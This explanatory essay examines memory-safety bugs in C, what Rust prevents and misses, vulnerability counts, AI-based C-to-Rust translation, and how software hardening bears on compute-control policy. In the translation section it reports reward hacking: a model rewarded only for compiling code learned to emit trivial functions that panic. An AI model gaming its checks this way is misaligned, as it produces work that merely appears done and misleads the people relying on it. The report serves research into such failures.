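# Rewriting legacy software into memory-safe code with AI, and whether it could end the need for compute controls

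## Memory bugs, Rust, and the case for temporary compute controls

A program is memory-safe if it can read and write only memory it is entitled to use, and only while that memory is still valid. Programs in C and C++ are memory-safe only if their authors take care at every step. The two languages date from the 1970s and 1980s, and they underlie most operating systems and much of the software that runs power stations, waterworks, hospitals and telephone networks. A memory error in such a program can let an attacker take control of the machine. Newer languages prevent most of these errors. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, does so while running about as fast as C, so it is the usual candidate for replacing old C code.

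Rewriting by hand is expensive, and most owners of old software have never attempted it. AI systems can now do part of the work by translating C into Rust, and they can also find and repair flaws in code that stays in C. This has made the subject part of a debate about AI policy. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and some researchers want tighter limits, partly to keep terrorists and criminals from obtaining AI that can break into critical systems. If defenders could use AI to make those systems much harder to break into, limits meant to stop such attacks might be needed only until that work was finished.

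### How C programs go wrong

A running program keeps its data in numbered bytes of memory. In C, the programmer decides how many bytes to set aside for each item, keeps track of where the item is, and decides when to release the bytes for reuse. The program reaches an item through a pointer, which is a memory address stored as a value. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and for All* (2024), an announcement from the US defence research agency DARPA, traces memory-safety bugs partly to the programmer's freedom to manage memory directly, because a seemingly routine operation can corrupt memory by accident. The other cause is "undefined behaviour", which means that the C standard prescribes no outcome for many mistakes, so the program may crash, carry on unharmed or do something that an attacker can use.

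In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory (the buffer) that it set aside. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a keynote at the 2026 NDSS security symposium, Dan Wallach showed one in a program of about a dozen lines. The program checks a password. It sets aside eight bytes for the user's text and also keeps a number, `success`, which starts at zero. A standard function, `strcpy`, copies the text into the eight bytes. If the text matches `s3cr8tpw`, the program sets `success` to one. It then prints "Welcome!" if `success` is anything other than zero.

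`strcpy` does not check the size of the destination. It copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C. Suppose the compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) has placed `success` directly after the buffer, and a user types the letter "a" nine times. The first eight letters fill the buffer. The ninth overwrites `success`, which now holds 97, the numerical code for "a". The comparison with the password fails, but the last step checks only whether `success` is zero. Because it isn't, the program accepts the user anyway.

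Even the correct password does not fit, because its eight characters and the closing zero need nine bytes. The extra zero overwrites a number that is already zero, so the program appears to work, and a tester who tried only the correct password and a short wrong one would not notice the bug. If memory were arranged differently, the same long input might damage something else, or nothing important.

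A much longer input can do more damage, because the machine usually stores, near a function's data, the address at which the program should continue once the function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address with a chosen value can send the program to other instructions. The *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI lists data corruption, exposure of sensitive data, crashes and unauthorised code execution among the results of buffer overflows, and notes that attackers often use such overflows to get initial access to an organisation's network. Reading past the end of a buffer is also dangerous. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, arose because the code trusted a length that the other party supplied. An attacker could claim to have sent more data than they had, and receive whatever lay next in memory.

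A use-after-free bug occurs when a program frees a block of memory, keeps the old pointer, and later uses it. By then another part of the program may have stored other data there. An attacker who can influence that data can feed the program false values, sometimes including the address of the next instruction to run.

Programmers have known about these problems for decades. Wallach lists twelve countermeasures for C, including developer training, fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures), random placement of data in memory, and sandboxes that confine the damage. The Chrome browser uses sandboxing and still has security problems. Recent Apple processors go further and can halt a program when a write meant for one block of memory lands in another, but that doesn't protect older computers still in use.

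### What Rust forbids, and what it allows

Wallach asked Google's Gemini to rewrite the password program in "safe, idiomatic, simple Rust". Idiomatic code is what a skilled user of the language would write, which makes it readable and maintainable. The Rust version stores the user's input in a text value that records its own length and has as much room as the input needs, and it compares that value directly with the password. It omits the `success` number, which it doesn't need, and it rejects nine letters "a" as a wrong password. If the user supplies no text, the Rust program exits quietly, whereas the C program tries to copy from an invalid address.

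Wallach called the translation perfect, which seems fair for this program. It removes the hole, which a literal copy would have kept, but it leaves in place a weakness unrelated to memory. The password is stored in plain text in the program, where anyone who obtains the file can look for it.

Most of Rust's protection comes from checks the compiler makes before the program runs. Rust's *Ownership* page gives three rules: each value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and when the owner goes out of scope (when the program leaves the section of code where the owner exists), the program drops the value. Programmers in safe Rust do not free memory by hand, and because each value has only one owner, the program frees each block of memory only once.

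Ownership can pass from one part of a program to another. Brown University's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter from a teaching edition of the standard Rust textbook, gives the example of a variable, `first`, that holds the text "Ferris". The program passes the text to a function that adds " Jr." to it. The longer text no longer fits in its block of memory, so the function copies it to a larger block and frees the old one. `first` still contains the old address, so reading it afterwards would be a use-after-free. The compiler rejects any program that uses `first` after it passes ownership of the text to the function, whether or not the text outgrew its block.

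Handing over ownership at every step would be tedious, so Rust also lets code borrow a value through a reference, a pointer that does not own what it points to. Brown University's *References and Borrowing* says that data should never be aliased (reachable through more than one name) and changed at the same time. For example, a program might have a list of three numbers and a reference to the third. If the program adds a fourth number and the list has no spare room, Rust moves the list to a larger block of memory, which would leave the reference pointing to freed memory. The compiler therefore forbids any change to the list while the reference is still in use. The same program compiles if the addition comes after the last use of the reference. Rust also requires data to outlive every reference to it.

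Some errors depend on numbers that exist only once the program is running, such as a list position typed in by a user. Safe Rust catches these with a bounds check during execution. In an example from Brown University's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!*, a program tries to read the element at index 99 of a three-element list. In C, it might read whatever is stored where that element would be, whereas in Rust it panics, meaning that it stops with an error message. The check turns a possible break-in into a crash, which is much better for most software. But a crash may itself be serious in a pump controller or a hospital monitor. Wallach attributes a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare to a crash in Rust code that required a value where there was none.

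Rust's compiler rejects some valid programs because, as the textbook chapter *Unsafe Rust* explains, this is better than accepting some invalid ones. But operating systems and device drivers sometimes have to do things that no compiler can verify, so Rust has an `unsafe` keyword, which marks sections where the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. The Rust project's guide to unsafe code lists five operations allowed in these sections, including following a raw pointer and calling functions written in C. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* stresses that the compiler's other checks stay on.

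A tool can translate C into unsafe Rust that compiles but is no safer than the original. Wallach gives the example of a three-line greeting program that an automatic translator expanded into more than thirty lines of largely unsafe Rust without removing the original's fault. The share of translated code that is safe Rust is therefore one of the main ways to judge TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), the DARPA programme that Wallach manages, and every similar effort.

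If every line of C and C++ became safe Rust, according to Wallach, buffer overflows, use-after-free and type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another, would disappear. Some other faults would become rarer. Attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre, which extract secrets through processor timing, would remain possible, and so would logic errors. For example, a program in any language can pass untrusted text to a database as a command. The Rust guide lists "Delete the production database" among the things that count as safe. CISA also warns that using a memory-safe language in one part of a package does not fix unsafe code in the libraries around it.

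### Why limits on computing power buy time

Compute controls limit who can obtain or use the large quantities of AI chips that the strongest models require. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for a demanding version in which states treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and their recipient. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and a chip that crossed a border without permission could disable itself. These controls are meant to stop terrorist groups and small pariah states from obtaining AI that can attack infrastructure or help design a pathogen.

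They argue for compute controls on the grounds that computing power largely determines what a model can do (they cite a correlation of over 95% between compute and performance on standard benchmarks), and that chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that officials can count and track. Both points are sound, but it doesn't follow that a given level of performance will always take the same amount of compute, and the historical record suggests it won't.

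*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations produce, and both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The price performance of machine learning chips has doubled roughly every two years, while the compute needed for a given result in image classification has halved every nine months. Together, at those rates, these gains cut the price of a fixed result by a factor of about three and a half each year. Image classification is a narrow field and the figures are several years old, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict when hacking skill will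 spread.

Rising efficiency has two effects in their model. The access effect is that more actors can afford any given level of performance as its price falls. The performance effect is that each actor gets better performance for the same money. For example, a few companies that spend enormous sums are the first to reach a new capability, such as skill at breaking into industrial control systems. A larger number of middling firms get there later, and individuals and small collectives with little to spend get there last. By then the biggest spenders have moved on to something stronger.

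Chip controls cap the compute that an outsider can gather. The cap may hold while its effect wears off, because each year the same number of chips yields a more capable model. Tightening the cap delays when outsiders reach a given capability, but only for a time. As the compute required shrinks, officials also have to watch ever smaller buyers. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in their model that affect the length of the delay. Leading companies have increased their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives the capability away at once, and outsiders then need only enough chips to run it. The same is true for a thief who copies the weights.

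The delay is valuable because of the performance effect. During the delay, the leading developers have stronger models than attackers will get, and defenders can use them. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between discovery and proliferation critical for building defences. In their view, whether defence succeeds depends on how large the lead is, whether defenders get permission to work inside sensitive networks, and whether the field inherently favours attack. They give biology as an example of a field that may favour attack, since even a very good protein model may not lead to a cure for a toxic agent created with the help of a somewhat weaker one.

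### The adaptation buffer

If the delay is bound to end, a policy that only prolongs it will eventually fail. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this argument against Hendrycks and colleagues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts their account of the danger but rejects indefinite nonproliferation as the answer. She distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced systems are at the moment, and those always take huge computing clusters. Misuse by terrorists involves fixed-capability targets, which are particular skills, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. The compute needed for a particular skill keeps falling.

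She turns the uranium comparison around to argue that controls on a fixed AI capability would become both more intrusive and less effective over time. If bomb-making improved every year, so that a weapon took less uranium at lower enrichment, inspectors could begin with a handful of enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

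Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer instead, her term for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests a large effort to help infrastructure operators rework their practices, defensive tools built on the best available models, and plans for recovering from a major attack, though she offers these as a non-specialist's sketch. She also favours lengthening the buffer through better forecasts of dangerous capabilities and limited restrictions that delay wide availability. Her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore narrower than her title suggests, because she accepts temporary controls as long as somebody uses the time to prepare. She doesn't promise that the time will be enough, since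 a new technique might suddenly make models that are already widespread far better at hacking, or infrastructure might prove too hard to overhaul.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places the same choice in a wider framework, which traces harm from AI through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Chip controls act on the first two stages. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the damage that follows. It can make harmful use harder or costlier (avoidance), stop an attempted attack from succeeding (defence), or limit the consequences of a successful one (remedy).

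In Bernardi and colleagues' example of terrorists using AI against critical infrastructure, finding and patching vulnerabilities counts as defence, and rewriting C in Rust would too. Backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting an electricity grid count as remedy. Remedies reduce how much the rewriting has to achieve. For example, a town can live with weaker software if it can also run its water pumps by hand. But adaptation is often slow even when everybody knows what to do. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood.

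Defenders got an adaptation buffer in 2026. On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for public release, and gave about 50 industry partners access so they could strengthen their defences first, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The buffer came from one company's release decision and involved no new limit on chips, so it could last only until another developer made a comparable model widely available. In June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards to act within months rather than years, according to Aspen Digital.

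### When hardening would be enough

The argument for temporary controls depends on the order of events. Let *S* be the date when AI with a given level of attack skill would become widely available without controls, *D* the delay that controls add, and *H* the date when hardening reaches the systems that matter.

- If *H* comes before *S*, controls are unnecessary for this purpose.
- If *H* falls between *S* and *S* + *D*, controls are worth having, and governments can lift them once the hardening is in place.
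- If *H* comes after *S* + *D*, attackers get their opportunity anyway, and the controls have only shortened it.

So hardening ends the need for compute controls against cyberattack only if the hardened software is installed on the systems that matter before comparable attack capability spreads. A patch, which is a change to a program that removes a flaw, protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. Similarly, a Rust version of a controller's software does not protect a plant that still runs the C version.

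Attackers will also keep getting better. Next year's models may find flaws that this year's missed, so defenders who find and fix flaws one at a time have to keep searching at least as well as attackers do. Rewriting the code in safe Rust eliminates buffer overflows however skilled the attacker is, provided the compiler and the unsafe sections are sound. That is the best reason to consider a rewrite, even though repairing the old code is usually quicker.

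The test covers only cyberattacks. For engineered pathogens, Toner lists different preparations, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She also leaves open the use of chip controls to limit how many actors can build frontier systems, and she doubts that adaptation would work as well against the risk of losing control of AI systems more capable than people. Governments that restrict chips for any of these reasons would still have those reasons after all C code had been replaced.

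## Vulnerability counts: how many flaws a memory-safe language would prevent

The benefit to defenders of a complete rewrite in safe Rust depends on what share of the flaws attackers can exploit are memory-safety bugs. The usual estimate is about 70%, but counts from individual projects range from less than 20% to 76%.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Wallach puts the share of reported vulnerabilities that a memory-safe language would prevent at roughly 70% in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, and credits a talk that Dave Weston of Microsoft gave at the BlueHat IL security conference in May 2023. The figure comes from Microsoft and Google, which both maintain very large programs in C and C++. Microsoft counts flaws in its products that received a CVE number, the identifier used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Google counts Chrome bugs that the developers rated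 as severe. Both counts include only flaws that somebody found and reported, whether or not an attacker ever used them.

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress for a $100 million programme of AI-assisted rewriting, applies the figure to all vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, including software that neither company counted. Data from Windows and Chrome can't support a claim that broad, because both programs are enormous and spend much of their time processing files and web pages from strangers.

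The figure also doesn't measure the share of attacks that memory safety would stop. In its estimate of savings, IFP assumes that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities. If 700 of 1,000 flaws were memory-safety bugs, attackers would exploit about five of the 1,000, and anywhere from none to all of those five could be memory-safety bugs.

Memory-safety bugs may well make up a good share of the five, since they can give an attacker control of the whole machine. IFP attributes Slammer, WannaCry and Heartbleed to such bugs and puts the damage from each in the billions of dollars. Its example of a badly maintained library is Log4j, whose 2021 vulnerability let Chinese and Iranian attackers and ransomware gangs into critical systems around the world. But Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language, and IFP concedes in a footnote that the flaw was unrelated to memory. IFP also acknowledges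 that many attackers get in by deceiving people, and it expects attackers to turn to other methods as memory-safety bugs become scarce.

### Android's record

Android, Google's phone operating system, has the best record of what happens when a large project changes language. Memory-safety bugs made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not simply due to a rise in other flaws. In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The 2025 data cover changes to Google's own code and to open-source code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. They omit the last couple of months of the year, but Vander Stoep expected little change because Android works to a 90-day patch window.

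Google achieved this without replacing most of its old code. It rewrote some sensitive components, but focused on preventing vulnerabilities in new code, increasingly by writing it in Rust.

This works because programmers introduce bugs when they write or change code. Testers, researchers and users find those bugs over the following years, and unchanged code gains no new ones. Recent code therefore holds a disproportionate share of the bugs. Once the recent code is in Rust, the total falls even though millions of lines of C++ remain.

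That is encouraging for anyone who can't afford a full rewrite, but old code becomes safer only relative to the people and tools searching it. The flaws left after ten years are the ones those searchers missed, and a much better searcher may find many of them. Android's record up to 2025 mostly predates AI systems that are this good at finding flaws, so it is weak evidence that old C++ can safely be left alone now.

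The evidence for Rust itself is stronger. Google (2025) found about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Android's Rust than in its C and C++. This was not a controlled experiment, because Google chose which components to write in Rust and who would write them. The exact ratio is also uncertain, because the Rust code had so few vulnerabilities that one more would change it noticeably. But Android's Rust code is new, and new code usually has more bugs than old code, so its age should have raised its vulnerability rate. The choice of components could hardly explain such a large difference.

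Android's developers made at least one memory-safety mistake in Rust, CVE-2025-48530, but caught it before release. They also found Rust quicker to work with. Google spent 25% less time reviewing Rust changes and had to withdraw them a quarter as often as other changes.

### curl's much lower count

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and a great many other programs use it. It is written in C. By mid-November 2026 its developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, judged that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17.3%. A Rust version would still have had the other 67.

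Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was responding to two AI-produced rewrites of it. He doesn't believe in rewrites into any language, and this may have influenced how he sorted the vulnerabilities, which takes judgement. But few people know the code as well as he does. His figure also assumes that a rewrite would introduce no new flaws.

One reader replied that 14 vulnerabilities sounded like a very good reason to switch, and argued that such counts leave out the improvements developers never attempt in C because a mistake would be too dangerous. Stenberg disagreed, saying that developers can change code without fear when they have a good architecture, test suite and tools, and that curl has never held back a feature because of its language. That may well be true of curl, which has thousands of test cases and merges about 11 changes a day, but it is a poor guide to a neglected library with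 one volunteer and hardly any tests.

### Why the shares differ

| Software and period | What the count covers | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Windows and Chrome | Reported flaws (Windows), severe flaws (Chrome) | About 70% |
| Android, 2019 | Vulnerabilities across the platform | 76% |
| Android, 2024 | Vulnerabilities across the platform | 24% |
| Android, 2025 | Vulnerabilities across the platform | Below 20% |
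| curl, 2026 to mid-November | Vulnerabilities the project confirmed | 17.3% |

Some of the variation reflects what the programs do. A parser is code that turns incoming bytes, such as a web page or a PDF, into data the program can use. It is often the first code to handle an attacker's input, and in C it has to keep track of lengths and positions. Wallach suggests that hand-written parsers are "arguably" the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++ programs. The estimate is rough, but it fits browsers, which consist largely of parsers for complicated formats. A parser in a safe language can still interpret its input incorrectly, and programs base security decisions on parser output.

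A project's age and testing also affect how many of its flaws a memory-safe language would prevent. The curl project is about 30 years old, and its developers have spent much of that time removing the mistakes that tests and fuzzing expose. They fixed around 200 bugs in the roughly three weeks that one of the AI rewrites took. Tests and fuzzing catch memory errors comparatively easily because these errors often crash the program, so the flaws that survive in a well-tested project tend to be ones that don't cause crashes.

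The counts also differ in what they include. Chrome's count excludes minor bugs, which probably raises the memory-safety share, because memory errors tend to be severe. Stenberg's 17.3% gives every vulnerability equal weight, so the 14 memory-safety bugs could account for more than 17.3% of the danger. Android's total includes Java and Kotlin code, where memory-safety bugs are rare.

Kobzol (2026) argues in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that comparing CVE counts for Rust and C programs is even more misleading. If a C program passes a bad pointer to a library function and corrupts memory, C programmers usually blame the program. Rust programmers blame the library if any safe Rust code could corrupt memory by using it, even if no existing program uses it that way. So some Rust CVEs describe a danger that has never arisen in practice, while the C equivalent would not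 be recorded.

AI is now changing which flaws people find. A logic bug breaks the rules a program is supposed to follow, for example by granting access to the wrong user. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The company's researchers collected 21 old logic bugs from four pieces of software and gave AI models the unrepaired source code. A model succeeded if it produced an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 found none of the 21 when it used fuzzing and 11 when it read the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one by reading the code, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

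As researchers find more logic bugs, the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors will fall, even where nobody has removed any memory errors. This may already have lowered curl's figure for 2026. The growing number of logic bugs found should also concern defenders, because attackers can use the same kind of AI model to look for flaws that Rust doesn't prevent.

How much a rewrite protects a program depends on the share of flaws it removes and on the attacker's skill. Suppose a program has 100 usable flaws and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%. If a rewrite removes 17 flaws, the chance drops to 81%, and if it removes 70, to 45%. But if better AI raises the attacker's chance to 10% per flaw, the attacker succeeds 96% of the time with 30 flaws left. These numbers are invented,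 and real flaws are not equally easy to find or independent of each other, but removing most of the flaws still protects much less against a strong attacker than against a weak one.

### What auditors found in Ubuntu's Rust utilities

Ubuntu, Canonical's version of Linux, has replaced many of its basic command-line utilities with Rust versions. Auditors who examined the Rust versions found no buffer overflows, use-after-free bugs or reads of uninitialised memory, but they did find many other security bugs.

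The largest group involved file paths, according to corrode, a Rust consultancy. A program sends the operating system one request to check a path, for example to confirm that it leads to an ordinary directory, and a second request to act on it. Between the two requests, an attacker who can write to the parent directory can replace part of the path with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. The operating system looks up the path again for the second request, so an administrator who meant to delete a temporary folder might delete system files instead.

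Rust's ownership rules don't prevent these bugs, because another program is changing data on the disk. The most convenient functions in Rust's standard library make the mistake easy, since they take a path and look it up again on every call. A careful programmer avoids it by opening the file or directory once and reusing that handle. Because of these bugs, Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the older GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, the commands for copying, moving and deleting files.

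Another fault arose when a program looked up a user's name after confining itself to part of the file system. The lookup can load library code from that part, so an attacker who controls it can make a program with administrator rights run their code.

Small differences from the original utilities were a security risk too. Administrators' scripts depend on details such as which options a command accepts and what number it returns on failure. If the Rust version returns "success" where the old one reported an error, a script may continue when it should have stopped. A rewrite can remove one class of flaws and still introduce others that the old program's developers had dealt with years ago.

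### Wrong logic, stolen accounts and safe crashes

Kobzol's example of a mistake possible in any language is forgetting to restrict the administrators' page to administrators. Cargo, the tool Rust programmers use to build programs and download packages, had a logic bug that received a CVE in May 2026.

Safe Rust also allows mistakes in converting between number types, which corrode's *Pitfalls of Safe Rust* lists among the errors that the compiler doesn't catch. For example, a program may convert 300 to a type that holds only 0 to 255, and get 44. In C, using the wrong number as a length can cause a buffer overflow. Safe Rust prevents the overflow but not the wrong number, which could be a payment or a dose.

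Attackers can also target the people who publish software. On August 20, 2026, the Rust project's security team learned that a package called `proc-macro1` downloaded malware when a programmer built software with it. The Russian-language report *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026) says the team then found that somebody had published a new version of `arrayref`, a widely used package, that depended on the malicious one, and had marked the recent good versions as withdrawn. They had done the same to two other packages by the same author. The team removed the malicious versions, restored the good ones and locked the author's account. It believes that the author was innocent and that an attacker had compromised their computer or login details. The attack did not need a memory error, because programmers' machines fetched and ran the attacker's code as part of normal work.

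Memory-safe code can still crash. Rust's `Option` type represents a value that may be missing, and programmers are supposed to handle both possibilities. They can skip this by calling `unwrap`, which returns the value if it exists and otherwise panics. According to Wallach, the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 came from such a call. Memory stayed safe, but customers lost service. Anyone who can send input that triggers a panic can cause the same kind of failure on purpose.

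### Memory-safety bugs in Rust's own foundations

The guarantee for safe Rust holds only if the code it relies on is correct. Every ordinary Rust program uses the standard library, which provides features such as lists, text and file access. Many of the library's functions are safe to call but contain unsafe code, so their authors must ensure that no safe program can misuse them. The library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks.

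In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced that it had found several memory-safety bugs in `std` and `core`, two of the main parts of Rust's standard library. The lab used Hyenas, the research version of an AI-powered vulnerability scanner codenamed MDASH. Bae (2026) explains in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that some of the bugs allow a program written entirely in safe Rust to trigger undefined behaviour, which the language is supposed to make impossible. Bae groups the bugs by what the unsafe code wrongly relied on.

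Some of it relied on other code not panicking. A library function may have to leave data briefly inconsistent. For example, while it rearranges a list, two positions may refer to the same item. If the function calls the programmer's own code at that moment and that code panics, Rust's cleanup may free the item twice.

Other functions relied on user-supplied code to behave correctly. Rust programmers can define how their own types behave, including how their values compare and what length they report. Suppose a library function gets a length of ten from a user's type and sets aside room for ten items. If the type then supplies eleven and the unsafe code doesn't check, the function writes the last item outside the buffer.

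The remaining bugs came from trusting the operating system. A function might call the system to fill a buffer and use the returned byte count without checking it. If that count is larger than the buffer, later code may read memory that belongs to something else.

Researchers had known about panics and misbehaving user code for years, and Bae concludes that library authors still find both hard to handle correctly. As a doctoral student, Bae had built Rudra, a tool that looks for memory-safety bugs in Rust. According to Georgia Tech's *New Bugs Identified in Popular Programming Language*, Rudra took three years to develop and doubled the number of known memory-safety bugs in six and a half hours. Bae says that with AI, researchers can now also find bugs at the boundary with the operating system.

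These findings weaken the claim that safe Rust eliminates buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs, but they don't mean that safe Rust is about as unsafe as C. A bug in a library function usually affects only programs that call it in an unusual way, and fixing the function once fixes it for everyone who uses the updated library. But Rust normally copies the library code a program needs into the finished program, so developers have to rebuild their programs and users have to install the new versions. Bae thinks Rust's standard is hard to meet and worth keeping.

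The Rust compiler also has bugs that let memory errors through. In its work on logic bugs, Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and Claude returned several dozen counterexamples. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that looks up an item in a table by row and column. The program frees the row while it is still working out the column. The compiler fails to connect the two steps, so the program ends up with a reference to freed memory. The bug dates from April 2019 and was still open on December 3, 2026. It is one of around 178 known problems of this kind.

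Anthropic calls these bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, which seems right, because an outsider can't exploit one in a finished program unless the program happens to contain the unusual code that triggers it. In October 2026 someone reported another bug, 11 years old, in the same part of the compiler. Owen (2026) notes in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the Rust project expects only deliberately malicious code to exploit it. The danger is greater for a company that compiles strangers' Rust code and relies on the language to contain it.

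For most owners of old software, the weakest point will be where Rust meets the C they haven't replaced. Programs often cross this boundary, the foreign function interface (FFI), because a Rust component needs an existing C library. Miri, the standard tool for detecting undefined behaviour while a Rust program runs, can't check the C code. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* describes an experiment that combined Miri with a tool that can execute the foreign code, and found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries. Three of the bugs were in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day. Translating a C program one piece at a time creates new boundaries with every piece, and they disappear only when the C on the other side is gone too.

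## Experiments in automatic translation from C to Rust

Tools that translate whole C programs automatically have existed for years, but their output was mostly unsafe Rust. Language models can now turn C programs of around 100,000 lines into safe Rust that compiles, and translations of smaller programs often pass every test the researchers supplied. The translations do worse on tests that were not used during translation, and few studies have run such tests.

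### What C leaves out

A translator has to supply information that isn't explicit in C code. For example, a C function that returns a user's name might return a pointer to text inside the user's record, which the caller must not free, or to a fresh copy, which the caller must free. The return type is `char *` in both cases. Rust uses a borrowed string (`&str`) for the first and an owned string (`String`) for the second, so the translator has to work out which one the programmer meant.

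C pointers also don't include the length of the data they point to. A C function that adds up a list of numbers receives the address of the first number and, usually, a separate count, but nothing in the language connects the two. A Rust function would normally receive a slice, which combines the address with the length needed for bounds checks. To produce a slice, the translator must determine which count belongs to which list.

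A void pointer is an address with no type attached. C programmers use one when a field can hold different kinds of data, or when they want to hide the data's details from other parts of the program. Safe Rust requires the data's type to be specified, so the translator must find the places where the program converts the pointer to a specific type, and these may be several files away.

libcsv, a C library that reads comma-separated files, has a setting that makes it report an empty field as a null pointer (one that points to no data) if the field has no quotation marks. This lets a program distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) found that GPT-4o had translated the field into a Rust type that can't be null, so the two lines became indistinguishable.

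Sometimes the translator has to redesign the program, because safe Rust forbids arrangements that C allows. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. The part of mujs that handles text-search patterns keeps pointers to its unfinished work in a shared record. If an error occurs, the program jumps out of several functions at once and uses the record to free the memory. The Rust version frees memory automatically and returns errors as ordinary values, so it no longer needs those pointers. But every function that used the record has to change.

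### Rules, language models and hybrids

c2rust, the best-known rule-based translator, avoids these questions. It replaces each C construct with a Rust construct that does the same thing, and turns C pointers into raw pointers, which the Rust compiler doesn't check. The result usually behaves like the original, including its memory errors.

Wang and colleagues ran c2rust on six interpreters. The Rust output for four of them passed every test in the project's suite. The output for mujs passed 184 of 187 tests and the output for picoc passed none of 154, because c2rust mishandled records whose last field varies in length. The Rust code was about two to four times as long as the C. pocketpy, a Python interpreter, grew from 23,271 lines to 97,354 and contained 7,701 raw pointer declarations. Crown, which analyses ownership to replace raw pointers with safe references, left 5,608.

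A language model can use variable names, comments and common programming habits as clues to what the programmer meant, which is why its output looks more like ordinary Rust. But it can leave things out or make them up. *CRISP & CLEAR*, a project description from Galois, a company that works on code translation, lists compiler errors, limits on how much text a model can handle and "hallucinations" among the problems of relying on AI alone.

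Hybrids combine the two methods. C2SaferRust, for example, starts from c2rust's output and has a language model rewrite it piece by piece. It keeps a rewrite only if the program still compiles and passes its tests, so there is a working program at every stage. But a lot of unsafe code can remain. In *SpeC2Rust*, Yao, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared several tools on eight C projects. c2rust left between 51% and 92% of the lines unsafe, and C2SaferRust left between 9% and 90%.

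Such a loop also needs tests that catch the model's mistakes. C2SaferRust accepted a rewrite of `tail`, a command that prints the end of a file, in which the model had stored a setting in the wrong variable. Hassnain found that a user who asked for the last three bytes got the last three lines.

Compilation is an even weaker check. In *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate C into Rust. When they rewarded it only for code that compiled, 97.9% of its translations compiled but none worked, because the model had learned to write trivial code, such as functions that just panic. When they added an equal reward for matching the original's behaviour or a reference translation, 60.7% compiled and 43.5% were correct.

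### TRACTOR and its benchmark

DARPA announced its TRACTOR programme in July 2024, and work began in June 2025. The programme aims to automatically translate old C code into Rust of the quality and style expected of a skilled Rust developer. Wallach says the six teams take very different approaches, from those centred on machine learning to those centred on programming language theory. Galois and its partners combine rule-based tools with language models. Aarno Labs (2025) says its system, Tenjin, refactors the C source and then translates it in several stages, driven by program analysis.

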